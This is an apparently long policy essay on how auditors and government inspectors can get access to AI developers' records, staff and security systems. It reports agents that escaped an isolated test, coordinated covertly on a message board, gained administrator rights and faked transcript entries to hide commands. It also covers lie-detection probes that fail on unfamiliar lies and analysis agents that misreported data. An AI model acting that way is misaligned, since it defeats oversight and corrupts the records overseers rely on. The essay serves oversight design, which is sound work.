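- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information. The auditor relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company.
- **AAL-3** takes still less for granted. The auditor would need access to the full range of relevant systems and internal processes.
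- **AAL-4** requires enough access for the auditor to rule out significant deception by the company.

Under the proposal, access should grow with the level and scope of the audit. It can include model internals, training processes, governance records, staff interviews and information on how the company allocates its computing power.

In the case of the escaped agent, an AAL-1 auditor might read the log the company gave her, while an AAL-2 auditor might also check it against network records. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that the company had no other agents running on undisclosed servers. Computing power is relevant here because undeclared agents would still use some.

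Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to start at AAL-1 and the leading ones to reach AAL-2 soon. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so nobody can yet promise that a determined company hasn't deceived its auditor. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work from wider auditing, though admitting this limit does little to promote it.

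The levels describe private audits. A government inspector may be able to rely on a company's statements somewhat more, because a developer that misleads the European Commission risks a large fine. But the threat of a fine gives little protection against honest mistakes or logs that an agent has altered without the company's knowledge.

### What deeper access buys

Developers resist giving deeper access because it exposes trade secrets and personal data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports experiments on how much an examiner gains from that access.

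They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model each probe could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and its size, a stand-in for its computing power. With the least access, a probe saw only the model's answer. Further steps added the scores or probabilities behind the answer, and then the hidden layers that process the input before the model answers, starting with the one closest to the output.

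The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, which sort cases into two classes, and asked the probes to estimate the gap in each. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising, because anyone who sees enough of a model's answers can measure the gap from them.

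Access mattered much more when the simulated developer cheated. In this case, the probes were used to detect whether a reported response was the model's real answer to a query or its answer to a different one. The researchers measured how often a probe rated a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the final answers scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. Access to the model's internals raised the average to about 0.69. An inspector who suspects a developer of switching answers therefore gains little from more queries without access to the internals, and even with that access she would be far from certain.

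For lie detection, the researchers used four publicly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Some had instructions to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. Adding one hidden layer to the probes raised their score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes with one hidden layer scored 0.92 using 100 transcripts, slightly better than probes with no hidden layers using 3,000, and 0.98 using 3,000 transcripts. On Mistral's model, however, further layers kept improving the score, and more data could make up for having fewer layers.

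These results suggest that an inspector could often work without access to all of a model's internals. But when the probes were tested on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. For one kind, in which models changed their answers under pressure from a harmful scenario, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. A developer that offers a lie detector's results as evidence of honesty should therefore have to disclose which kinds of lies the detector was trained on.

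The experiments also differ greatly from a real inspection. The classifiers had only five inputs, and the study did not vary access to logs, training data or documents, though Goyal and colleagues say their method could. Training data can matter a great deal. They cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only send it questions did not.

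### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is a good test of how such records work in practice. The agents involved in the Hugging Face breach were supposed to be isolated from one another, but many communicated through an improvised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators could see and how that limited their findings.

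OpenAI gave them two days on its premises at the end of July, two more in early August and another two in mid-August. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

Before they began, the investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had encouraged them. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and how well the company's safeguards had worked. The investigators could therefore report a lot about what the agents did, but almost nothing about what training had rewarded or whether monitoring should have caught the behaviour.

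The records they saw were substantial:

- about 1.2 million entries from the main message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files;
- around 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and unedited reasoning, many of them millions of words long.

On their first two visits, the investigators worked with only about 285 of these transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search was likely to miss agents that helped on the board without attacking anything. The investigators pointed out the gap before the third visit, and OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts (some of them duplicates) of agents that had used the board. Wijk and colleagues then expanded and revised their report significantly. If OpenAI had not invited them back, their conclusions would have rested on less than a quarter of the transcripts.

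They also checked for gaps by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking in their transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Because many transcripts were missing pieces, they put their actual coverage at a little over 90%. An inspector could run the same check wherever two sets of records describe the same events, though in this case both sets came from OpenAI.

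OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model and closed it to its own researchers, so the investigators couldn't test what it would do in a similar situation. They also had to ask OpenAI for each set of data. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

The agents made the records less reliable. More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that an agent had faked so that it appeared to have run a different command from the one it ran. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the researchers might have missed a better one. OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely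 that agents changed the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.

Finally, handing much of the analysis to AI agents was costly and risky. The investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, and OpenAI raised their usage limit tenfold between the first visit and the third. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

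A government inspector would face the same problem. At that price, one investigation would use 4% of CAISSI's annual budget unless the developer paid. Ideally, the inspector would use a model from a different company.

### What the November agreements cover

OpenAI's agreements with four research groups in November 2026 go beyond this in some ways. The company's announcement, as reported by ITPro, promises access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, but each group gets narrower access than that.

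| Assessor | What it will examine | Models and records | Main technical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | OpenAI may withhold material that is technically hard to provide, a security risk or protected intellectual property |
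| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, the model's attempts in training and tests, and monitoring records | One training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is not yet settled |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only; unedited reasoning; many past transcripts; the company's written safety arguments | Six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
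| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | No detailed public list of records |

Apollo and METR will be able to study what training rewarded, which was not possible in the summer investigation. METR will also set its own priorities when it examines the training run, instead of working through a fixed list of questions. Apollo is to examine whether models attempted subversion during internal use, so it will need more than selected logs from one incident.

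None of the published descriptions of the agreements includes a check that the released model is the one that was tested. Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

METR had asked for more in October, when it said that outside researchers studying unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, including training code and simulation tools, Mother Jones reports. OpenAI's general list includes source code, but the descriptions Mowshowitz quotes of what Apollo, METR and Transluce will receive do not mention it. The three groups may still get some of it, but without the grader's code, for example, METR would find it harder to explain why a deceptive attempt scored well.

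Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027 and will publish which of its requests OpenAI turned down, so outsiders will be able to judge how much the company's discretion mattered.

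### User conversations in the logs

Telemetry can also contain what members of the public typed. An internal test like the one behind the Hugging Face breach involves few or no customers. But an inspector checking whether monitoring works on a released model will need records of how people use it, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Whether a developer may hand over these conversations depends on where the users and the officials are.

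In the United States, the main obstacle is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. With some exceptions, it forbids companies that offer electronic communication or remote computing to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications. Congress wrote the Act with e-mail and rented computers in mind, and whether it covers chatbots is unsettled. A chatbot arguably provides remote computing, since it processes what customers send it. But the Act protects contents held by such a service only if the provider is not allowed to access them for purposes beyond storage and processing. A developer that trains on its customers' conversations may therefore fall outside the Act. A California appeals court accepted a similar argument about Snapchat and Facebook in *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), though the state's supreme court agreed to review the decision.

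If the Act does apply, it is poorly suited to routine inspections. Officials can use a criminal warrant to get conversations, but this requires probable cause. The Act also allows subpoenas for some contents if the customer receives notice, but a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for e-mail. The kind of warrant workplace inspectors can get without suspicion would probably not be enough. There are exceptions for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury and for users who consent, but neither would support regular inspections.

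The Act also treats private examiners differently from officials. A developer may give a private body account records that contain no conversations, such as login times, but it generally needs legal process or consent to give them to a government agency. An IVO could therefore receive records that a CAISSI official could not, unless a court regarded the IVO as acting for the government. Congress could remove these difficulties by writing an exception into a law on AI inspections, preferably with a limit on how inspectors may use what they receive.

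The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes it easier for European officials to obtain personal data. It lets a developer disclose such data when EU or national law requires it to, and a binding request under Article 91 of the AI Act should qualify. If the developer is free to ignore the request, it would need another justification, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the users' privacy. So it matters to developers whether the Commission's "simple" requests in August were binding.

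Even under a binding request, the developer may disclose only what is necessary. Under the GDPR's preamble, authorities should make such requests in writing, with reasons and only occasionally, and should not ask for an entire filing system. Continuous access to every European conversation would be hard to reconcile with these limits. Details about health, religion or sexuality need a further legal ground, and developers cannot easily filter them out of ordinary chat. The GDPR is stricter still when American officials want Europeans' conversations, because a foreign authority's order doesn't by itself justify a transfer. The developer would need a treaty or another ground that the regulation recognises.

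Inspectors can avoid some of these problems by taking a sample or by having the developer remove whatever identifies people. Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, but if the developer only replaces names with codes, the data remains personal for anyone who can match the codes to the names. The EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that such data might not count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people in it.

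Both methods have drawbacks for the inspector. If misbehaviour of some kind occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, a random sample of *n* will include at least one case with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including a case. She would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance. Sampling is even less effective for agents that work together. If she takes a random tenth of all transcripts, she will have both agents' transcripts for only about 1% of the exchanges between two agents.

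Removing identifying details can destroy evidence. OpenAI found the 1,196 transcripts for METR and Redwood by searching for part of a file path, a technical detail of the kind that automatic redaction may delete along with names and passwords. How much this matters depends on what the inspector is investigating. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in November 2025 to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Those may be enough to measure how often the chatbot reproduces newspaper articles, because it doesn't matter who asked. But an inspector tracing an escaped agent needs to know which account, server and password were involved.

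A reasonable compromise is for the developer to replace each account, server and password with its own code and use that code in every record. The inspector could then follow one agent through thousands of records without learning whose data it had touched, and ask the developer to reveal what a code stands for when she had a reason. But the developer would learn from each request what she was looking for.

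## Personnel records, interviews and internal messages

A log can show that an alert about an escaped agent went off at 2 a.m. and that nobody stopped the agent until noon, but it rarely shows the reason for the delay. The engineer on call may have thought the alert was false, or she may have asked for permission to stop the test and got no answer. An inspector has to interview staff or read their internal messages to find out.

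Proposals for this kind of access often mention only "personnel", without distinguishing the kinds of information this covers. A list of who can copy a model's weights is much less private than a disciplinary file, and neither helps much in finding out whether managers ignored a warning.

| Information | Question it can answer | Least intrusive record |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing and access lists | Who can copy the weights, and do they still need to? | Job titles with a code for each person, the date of last use and the date a manager last approved the access |
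| Vetting and disciplinary files | Does the company screen these people and act on warning signs? | The screening procedure and a random sample of decisions, without names |
| Interviews | Do staff follow the written policy? | Private conversations with a few people who do the work |
| Internal messages | What did managers know when they overruled safety staff? | Messages about one decision, between set dates |

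An insider threat is the danger that someone with legitimate access will steal or sabotage something. An inspector assessing this danger would naturally start with the list of people who have access, and developers already see the value of such records. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* requires subcontractors to confirm periodically that their staffing plans are accurate, and bars their staff from doing similar work for another AI lab at the same time unless OpenAI approves. An inspector's request for a comparable list of OpenAI's own staff would not be unusual.

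It is harder to find out whether managers overruled safety staff. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, OpenAI has broken up three safety teams: superalignment, AGI readiness and, most recently, preparedness. A staffing list would show that a team had gone, but not whether anyone had ignored its advice. Companies also reorganise for ordinary reasons. The inspector should first ask for the signed decision to release a model, with any written objections. If there are no written objections, she can interview the people who reviewed the model, and ask for internal messages only if their accounts conflict.

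### How nuclear plants vet their staff

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) leaves most vetting to the companies that run nuclear plants and inspects how they do it. It tightened the system after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to NRC's *access authorization*.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, a plant's operator must have "high assurance" that certain people are trustworthy and reliable, including anyone who may enter the plant's protected areas without an escort and anyone who could harm its safety or security electronically, even remotely. The closest equivalent at a frontier developer is an engineer who could copy the weights from a laptop at home.

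Before granting someone access, the operator must confirm her identity, question her past and present employers, review her full credit history and criminal record, and ask people outside her family about her reputation. A psychologist or psychiatrist must also assess her. The operator needs her signed consent before starting any of this, and she has a right to see and correct the information it collects. She may withdraw her consent, but that ends her application, and other plants can find out that she withdrew.

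After she starts work, she must promptly report any arrest, and her colleagues must report behaviour that worries them. For the most critical jobs, which include administering the plant's computer networks, the operator repeats the criminal and credit checks every three years and the psychological assessment every five.

Inspectors following the NRC's on-site procedure, *Access Authorization* (2023), read the operator's rules and a representative sample of its access decisions, but do not vet anyone themselves. They look for people who kept their access after failing to report an arrest or testing positive for alcohol or drugs. They also check that, at least every 31 days, a manager has reapproved the list of people who may enter the plant's vital areas. Everyone on the list must need access now, not just possibly in the future.

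Both practices would suit AI developers. A monthly review of who has access to the model weights would take little effort, and sampling keeps most files private. Suppose a developer has vetted 300 people and mishandled 15 of their files. A random sample of 50 files would include at least one of those 15 about 94% of the time, and the inspector would not open the other 250.

Other parts of the nuclear system would suit AI developers less well. When colleagues report an employee and the official in charge doubts her reliability, the nuclear operator must withdraw her access while it investigates. At an AI developer, a manager might see a researcher who keeps telling colleagues that the company is reckless as unreliable, and could use the rule to get rid of her. Nuclear operators also share the names of people they have refused access. There are so few frontier AI developers that one refusal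 could shut a researcher out of the field. NRC inspectors check that people who are refused or lose access can present their case to an independent reviewer, and an AI scheme would need that protection even more.

### Talking to staff at OpenAI

Private assessors depend on whatever contact the developer allows. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, one of the four announced in November 2026, has the most detailed published terms on this:

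- OpenAI selects the employees with whom Apollo may discuss confidential matters, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.
- If an employee who is not on the list approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports.
- Apollo must keep a record of formal conversations and work on OpenAI's equipment, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).
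- Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, in the terms that Mowshowitz quotes.

Each of these terms has a reasonable basis. Attestation, for instance, stops an assessor from publishing one engineer's faulty memory as fact. But together the terms make it hard to report bad news. Suppose an engineer who is not on the list wants to tell Apollo that her manager told her to ignore alerts. OpenAI would know that she had come forward before Apollo heard her account. If OpenAI then refused to attest to it and no document supported it, the public would learn only that something was missing.

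The assessors have no access to internal messages. *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession* (Thubron, 2025) relays Calvin French-Owen's account that he received around ten emails in about a year at OpenAI, and that everything else went through Slack, a messaging service. If that is still true, the assessors cannot see most of what OpenAI's staff write to each other.

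Von Arx, the Nightingale founder, also told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that employees "help you find your blind spots". Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, thinks embedded auditing will work only if auditors get the same access as employees and are not simply hired for a specific job. By the time he wrote this, OpenAI had fired him and two other safety researchers. Mowshowitz says the ostensible reason was that they had shared information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was right to fire them, their former colleagues will probably be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

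OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and that it has a process for giving assessors formal statements about things they learn informally. That answers part of the criticism, but the company still decides each request.

By early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had complained publicly that OpenAI was not giving the access it had promised, Infobae reports. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said that Meinke had misrepresented the company's initial offer, that assessors had contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither man identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so it is difficult to say who was right. Apollo can complain or withdraw, but it cannot compel an interview.

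### Would staff talk to officials?

An official with legal authority could insist on an interview, but might not learn much from it. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that a developer's safety team would leave if government experts sat down with them, and would go quiet in any Slack channel the experts joined. He says outside evaluators already know these teams and can tell when someone is joking. He therefore wants the government to secure access for third parties, who would spend time in the company's Slack and cafeteria, look at logs, ask to talk to executives, and have a direct line to the agencies. He also objects on principle to placing officials in private companies' offices, and compares the idea to the Chinese Communist Party's presence in companies.

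Experience in finance suggests that he is right about Slack. American brokers must preserve their business communications, partly so that regulators can read them. But staff at JPMorgan's brokerage arm discussed business on WhatsApp and by personal text message for years. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $125 million in 2021 and has since fined dozens of others for similar failures. Some staff probably used WhatsApp just because it was convenient, but if researchers knew that officials could read every channel at any time, many would move their frankest conversations elsewhere. The developer would lose a record that its own safety team might need. Access to messages about one incident, after it has happened, would do much less damage.

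Bank examiners have had more success with conversation. They meet managers regularly, may question a bank's officers under oath, and can examine an evasive bank more closely. Their more common failing, as at Silicon Valley Bank, has been hesitating to press banks on what they find. David Beim, a Columbia University professor, reviewed the New York Fed's supervision at its request and reported in 2009 that many of its staff thought examiners deferred too much to banks. The rapport that Leicht values can lead to the same deference, and he acknowledges the risk that evaluators will be captured.

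Examiners mostly talk to managers, though, many of whom expect to deal with regulators. Nuclear plants are a better comparison, because NRC inspectors also talk to ordinary workers. Rules reproduced on FindLaw let inspectors consult workers in private and entitle resident inspectors, who are based at the plant, to an office with "visual and acoustic privacy". Plant staff may not announce an inspector's arrival unless she asks them to.

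Under this system, the NRC receives hundreds of safety allegations in a typical year, many from plant employees and contractors. Workers who stay silent may fear their employer more than the government. At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, workers who had raised concerns complained of retaliation, and in 1996 the NRC ordered the owner to bring in an independent third party to oversee how it handled such cases.

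But the system can fail badly. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Resident inspectors had been at the plant while the damage developed, and the plant's operator later accepted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

The nuclear record therefore counts against the strong form of Leicht's claim, that staff will not talk to officials. It does not show whether they would say more to a private evaluator. AI researchers may have more reason than plant workers to be wary of the government, since many are foreign nationals who need its permission to stay. But they would soon realise that an evaluator in direct contact with the agencies might pass on what they said. Leicht accepts that evaluators could lose some of their familiarity with staff once the government makes their access mandatory.

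It seems sensible for outside evaluators to handle everyday contact with staff, and for officials to hold private interviews only after something has gone wrong. Employees would still need protection when they speak to either.

### Protection for employees who speak

In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about the risks of speaking out. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* reports that the signatories wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and a promise that companies would not retaliate. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that, according to Altman, OpenAI had removed clauses in May of that year that required employees to stay silent and let the company revoke their stock options.

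California's SB 53 protects employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who notices the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly protects reports of illegal conduct. In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

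In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows a person to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act has no similar provision for disclosures to an embedded private assessor. An engineer who suspects a crime may therefore be safer telling an official than an assessor, even if she knows the assessor and distrusts the official. Congress could close this gap by protecting anyone who truthfully answers an inspector's questions, whatever their job and whether or not they suspect a violation.

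An employee called to an interview may want a lawyer, and the Administrative Procedure Act lets anyone whom a federal agency compels to appear bring one. The company will often offer its own, but a lawyer who also represents the company may be reluctant to let her criticise it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once adopted a rule that let it exclude such lawyers from interviews. In *Professional Reactor Operator Society v. NRC* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the agency needed concrete evidence that the lawyer would obstruct the investigation. An AI law could instead make the company pay for a separate lawyer whom the employee chooses. Legal privilege may cover what she told the company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts.

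### Officials' files on researchers

The US Privacy Act of 1974 lets people see and correct many of the records that federal agencies hold on them, which can include an inspector's notes. It also requires agencies to publish a notice of each record system and to keep only what is relevant and necessary. With narrow exceptions, an agency may not record how people exercise their right to free speech, so an inspector generally could not note that a researcher had signed a letter criticising the president.

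These rights have large gaps. The Act protects American citizens and permanent residents. It does not protect researchers on temporary visas, except for limited rights given to citizens of some allied countries. Most of the Act applies only to records that an agency actually retrieves by a person's name or another identifier. In *Henke v. Department of Commerce* (1996), a federal appeals court held that records do not qualify merely because the agency could search them by name. The case concerned a grant programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISSI's parent agency. If CAISSI filed and searched interview notes by training run, the researchers named in them might have no right to see them. The Act would usually not apply to a private IVO at all.

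Since 2023, California law has let employees of large companies ask what personal information their employer holds about them, correct it and sometimes have it deleted. These rights bind the developer but not a federal inspector, and the developer may still comply with other laws and official inquiries.

Europe's GDPR is stricter about how a developer collects and hands over such information. Employees' consent rarely counts as freely given, because their employer has so much power over them. The signed form on which the NRC's system depends would therefore not be enough. As with users' conversations, the developer would normally need a law that required the disclosure. It could handle criminal records only under official control or with specific legal authority. Employees must generally be able to find out who receives their data. The European Commission's own officials must follow a separate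 but similar regulation.

None of these laws can undo a theft. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had taken background investigation records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A foreign intelligence service could use a stolen file on who has access to a frontier model's weights to choose whom to approach, and it might use the debts and medical problems recorded in a vetting file to work out how to approach them. Officials might also use such a file against a critic.

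An inspector can avoid much of this danger by leaving the names with the developer. For an access review, her notes might read "engineer 14, left the project in March, could still copy the weights in June". If she has to identify engineer 14 for an interview, she can keep the name apart from her other notes and delete it when she no longer needs it.

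## Security systems, and inspection without taking copies

A spy who knows which engineers can reach a model's weights still has to get past the developer's defences, and the developer's security records would show him how. They describe where the weights are, what protects them, and which protections failed when last tested. An inspector needs the same records to judge whether the developer is secure, but every copy she takes is another that a spy could steal.

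### What a security inspector checks

The weights are the most important thing to protect, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for them. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop organised cybercriminals and disloyal staff. Security has probably improved since then, but outsiders mostly have to rely on the developers' own accounts of it.

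| What she checks | Evidence she needs | What a thief would learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of the weights | A list of every stored copy; who holds the encryption keys; limits on how fast data can leave | Which copy is easiest to reach |
| Access controls | Accounts that can read the weights; who approved each one; a sample of logins | Whose password to steal |
| Network isolation | Network diagrams; firewall rules; live attempts to get out of a test environment | A route in from the internet |
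| Incident records | The cause, timing and repair of past break-ins and escapes | Which attacks worked, and how long staff took to notice |
| Penetration-test results | The full report; what the testers could attack; proof of repairs | Working attacks on anything still unrepaired |

In a penetration test, experts try to break into a system with its owner's permission. They may find no weaknesses only because the developer kept them away from its most important systems, so the inspector needs to know which systems they were allowed to attack.

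The limit on outgoing data slows down anyone trying to steal a model's weights. If the weights take up one terabyte and the servers holding them can send out only one gigabyte an hour, copying them takes about six weeks. An inspector would want to know whether the limit works and who can switch it off, and so would a thief.

An inspector should ask an engineer to try to reach the internet from inside a test environment that is meant to be isolated, and watch the attempt, because documents may not show whether the isolation works. OpenAI meant its test environment to be isolated before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and a network diagram would probably have shown it that way.

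Some of these records become less dangerous with time. A penetration-test report, for example, is of little use to an attacker once the developer has fixed the flaws it describes, so the inspector could read it immediately and take a copy only after the repairs. Delaying the copy doesn't help with network diagrams, because a developer can't rebuild its network after every inspection.

### How other industries inspect security

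*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compares American programmes that make private organisations protect dangerous materials or sensitive data. It gives the number of programmes as seven, but its overview lists eight, covering chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear power, classified contracts, other defence contracts, cloud services, health records and payment cards.

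Their clearest finding is that companies comply less when nobody checks. In the early years of the federal rules on health records, officials relied mainly on organisations' own assessments. When officials began auditing a sample of organisations, they found that many in the sample lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity at first, and audits in 2019 found that some lacked even multifactor authentication, a second check after the password. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win a contract.

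An inspection programme also needs enough competent inspectors. The health-records rules cover more than a million organisations, and at one point the office enforcing them had 60 investigators. Automated checks can help, but they can also make a company look more secure than it is. Some of the scanners used to certify companies under the payment-card rules missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious security holes passed.

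Frontier AI would be easier in this respect because it has so few developers. For the most dangerous models, Mitch and colleagues sketch a regime in which a new institute in the Commerce Department approves each developer's security plan, inspects in person and runs its own penetration tests. They don't claim this would work best, because too little public data exists on how secure companies became under the older programmes.

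Several of these programmes tell companies in detail how to protect sensitive information. Mitch and colleagues consider four elements essential to a programme (capable leadership, security requirements, verification and enforcement), but none of them concerns how well the government protects what its inspectors collect. This is a significant gap. In 2024, hackers broke into the government's own system for chemical-plant security records, which was part of one of the programmes in the study. A breach at a bank regulator shows more clearly how companies respond when this happens.

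### The breach at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises more than 1,000 American banks, including most of the largest. Hackers read its examiners' email from about May 2023 until February 2025. *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators’ emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025) puts the number of officials affected at about 103. A letter from four financial trade groups, published by SIFMA (2025), gives a figure of about 148,000 emails. SC Media's *Hackers accessed 150,000 emails of 100 US bank regulators at OCC* gives more than 150,000, starting in June 2023.

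The hackers got into the mailboxes through a single service account, a login meant for software rather than a person, which had administrator privileges. On 11 February 2025 Microsoft noticed unusual activity in the account, and the OCC disabled it the next day.

Working out what the hackers had read took much longer. On 26 February, the OCC (2025) announced that there was "no indication of any impact to the financial sector". On 8 April, it told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. A week later, officials still had not read all the stolen messages, according to *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025). Some banks learned from the press how serious the breach was.

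The banks had good reason to worry, because they regularly give the OCC assessments of their own vulnerabilities. They sometimes also give it the contents of National Security Letters, which are secret government demands for information and can name the targets of counterterrorism investigations. At that point, nobody had told the banks whether the hackers had obtained anything about their cybersecurity.

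JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending information to the OCC electronically. S&P Global Market Intelligence also names Bank of America among the banks that paused some sharing. Citigroup, which a consent order had placed under tighter oversight, kept sharing information as before. David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, told Robertson and colleagues that the banks' response signalled "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC".

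That seems too strong, because the banks restricted the OCC's keeping of copies, but examiners working inside the banks could still see what they needed. Still, the OCC had some of the strongest inspection powers in American law, and once large banks no longer trusted it with copies, they limited how it could use those powers. An AI inspector with weaker powers should expect at least as much resistance after a similar breach.

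In their letter, the trade groups asked for the restriction to become permanent. They wanted banks to keep penetration-test results and details of weak controls on their own systems, where officials could read them in person or on a bank's computer that limited downloading, copying and printing. They also complained that bank staff received around 100 requests for information before an examination and another 75 to 100 during it, a quarter of which duplicated other agencies' requests. Banks benefit from giving regulators less, so their figures deserve some caution. But their complaint about double standards was reasonable, because banks must report a serious computer incident to their regulators within 36 hours.

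The three main federal banking agencies accepted much of this in July 2026. A bank now tells examiners which records it considers highly sensitive, and the two sides discuss how to limit what the agency stores. WBK's *Federal Banking Regulators Institute New Protocols for Protecting Highly Sensitive Supervisory Information* lists network diagrams, detailed penetration-test results and technical details of weak controls among the likely examples. Examiners may read such records at the bank or on its systems. If they need to keep something, a redacted or summarised version may be enough, according to Lofchie's *Bank Regulators Set Coordinated Approach to Handling Sensitive Information Requested During Examinations*.

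Under the agencies' statement, published by the Federal Reserve (2026), they can still see the information at any time during an examination. American Banker's *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* reports that supervisors may still require sensitive materials. The agencies also promised to tell banks about any material breach of confidential supervisory information within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevents them.

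This is a sensible starting point for AI. CAISSI, formerly CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department, where hackers linked to China read the email of the then secretary, Gina Raimondo, in 2023. It is also small and would struggle to defend records of every developer's weaknesses, and a single break-in could expose them all. Leaving the records with the developers spreads the risk but doesn't remove it. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum, also in 2023.

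### Reading rooms and remote queries

The simplest way to inspect records without taking them away is to use a reading room, usually on the developer's premises, where inspectors can read records but not copy them. American courts have long used a similar arrangement in software cases, where one side's experts read the other's source code on a computer with no internet connection.

When an inspector reads files in a reading room without taking copies, a breach at her agency can expose only what she wrote down. But a dishonest developer can give her doctored or incomplete files, or keep her away from the place she needs to inspect. Theranos, a blood-testing company, reportedly showed a state inspector one laboratory in 2013 while keeping her away from another, where it ran its own unreliable machines. The inspector's best defence is to choose what she sees and compare it with records held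 by someone else, such as the firewall logs of a company that an AI agent attacked.

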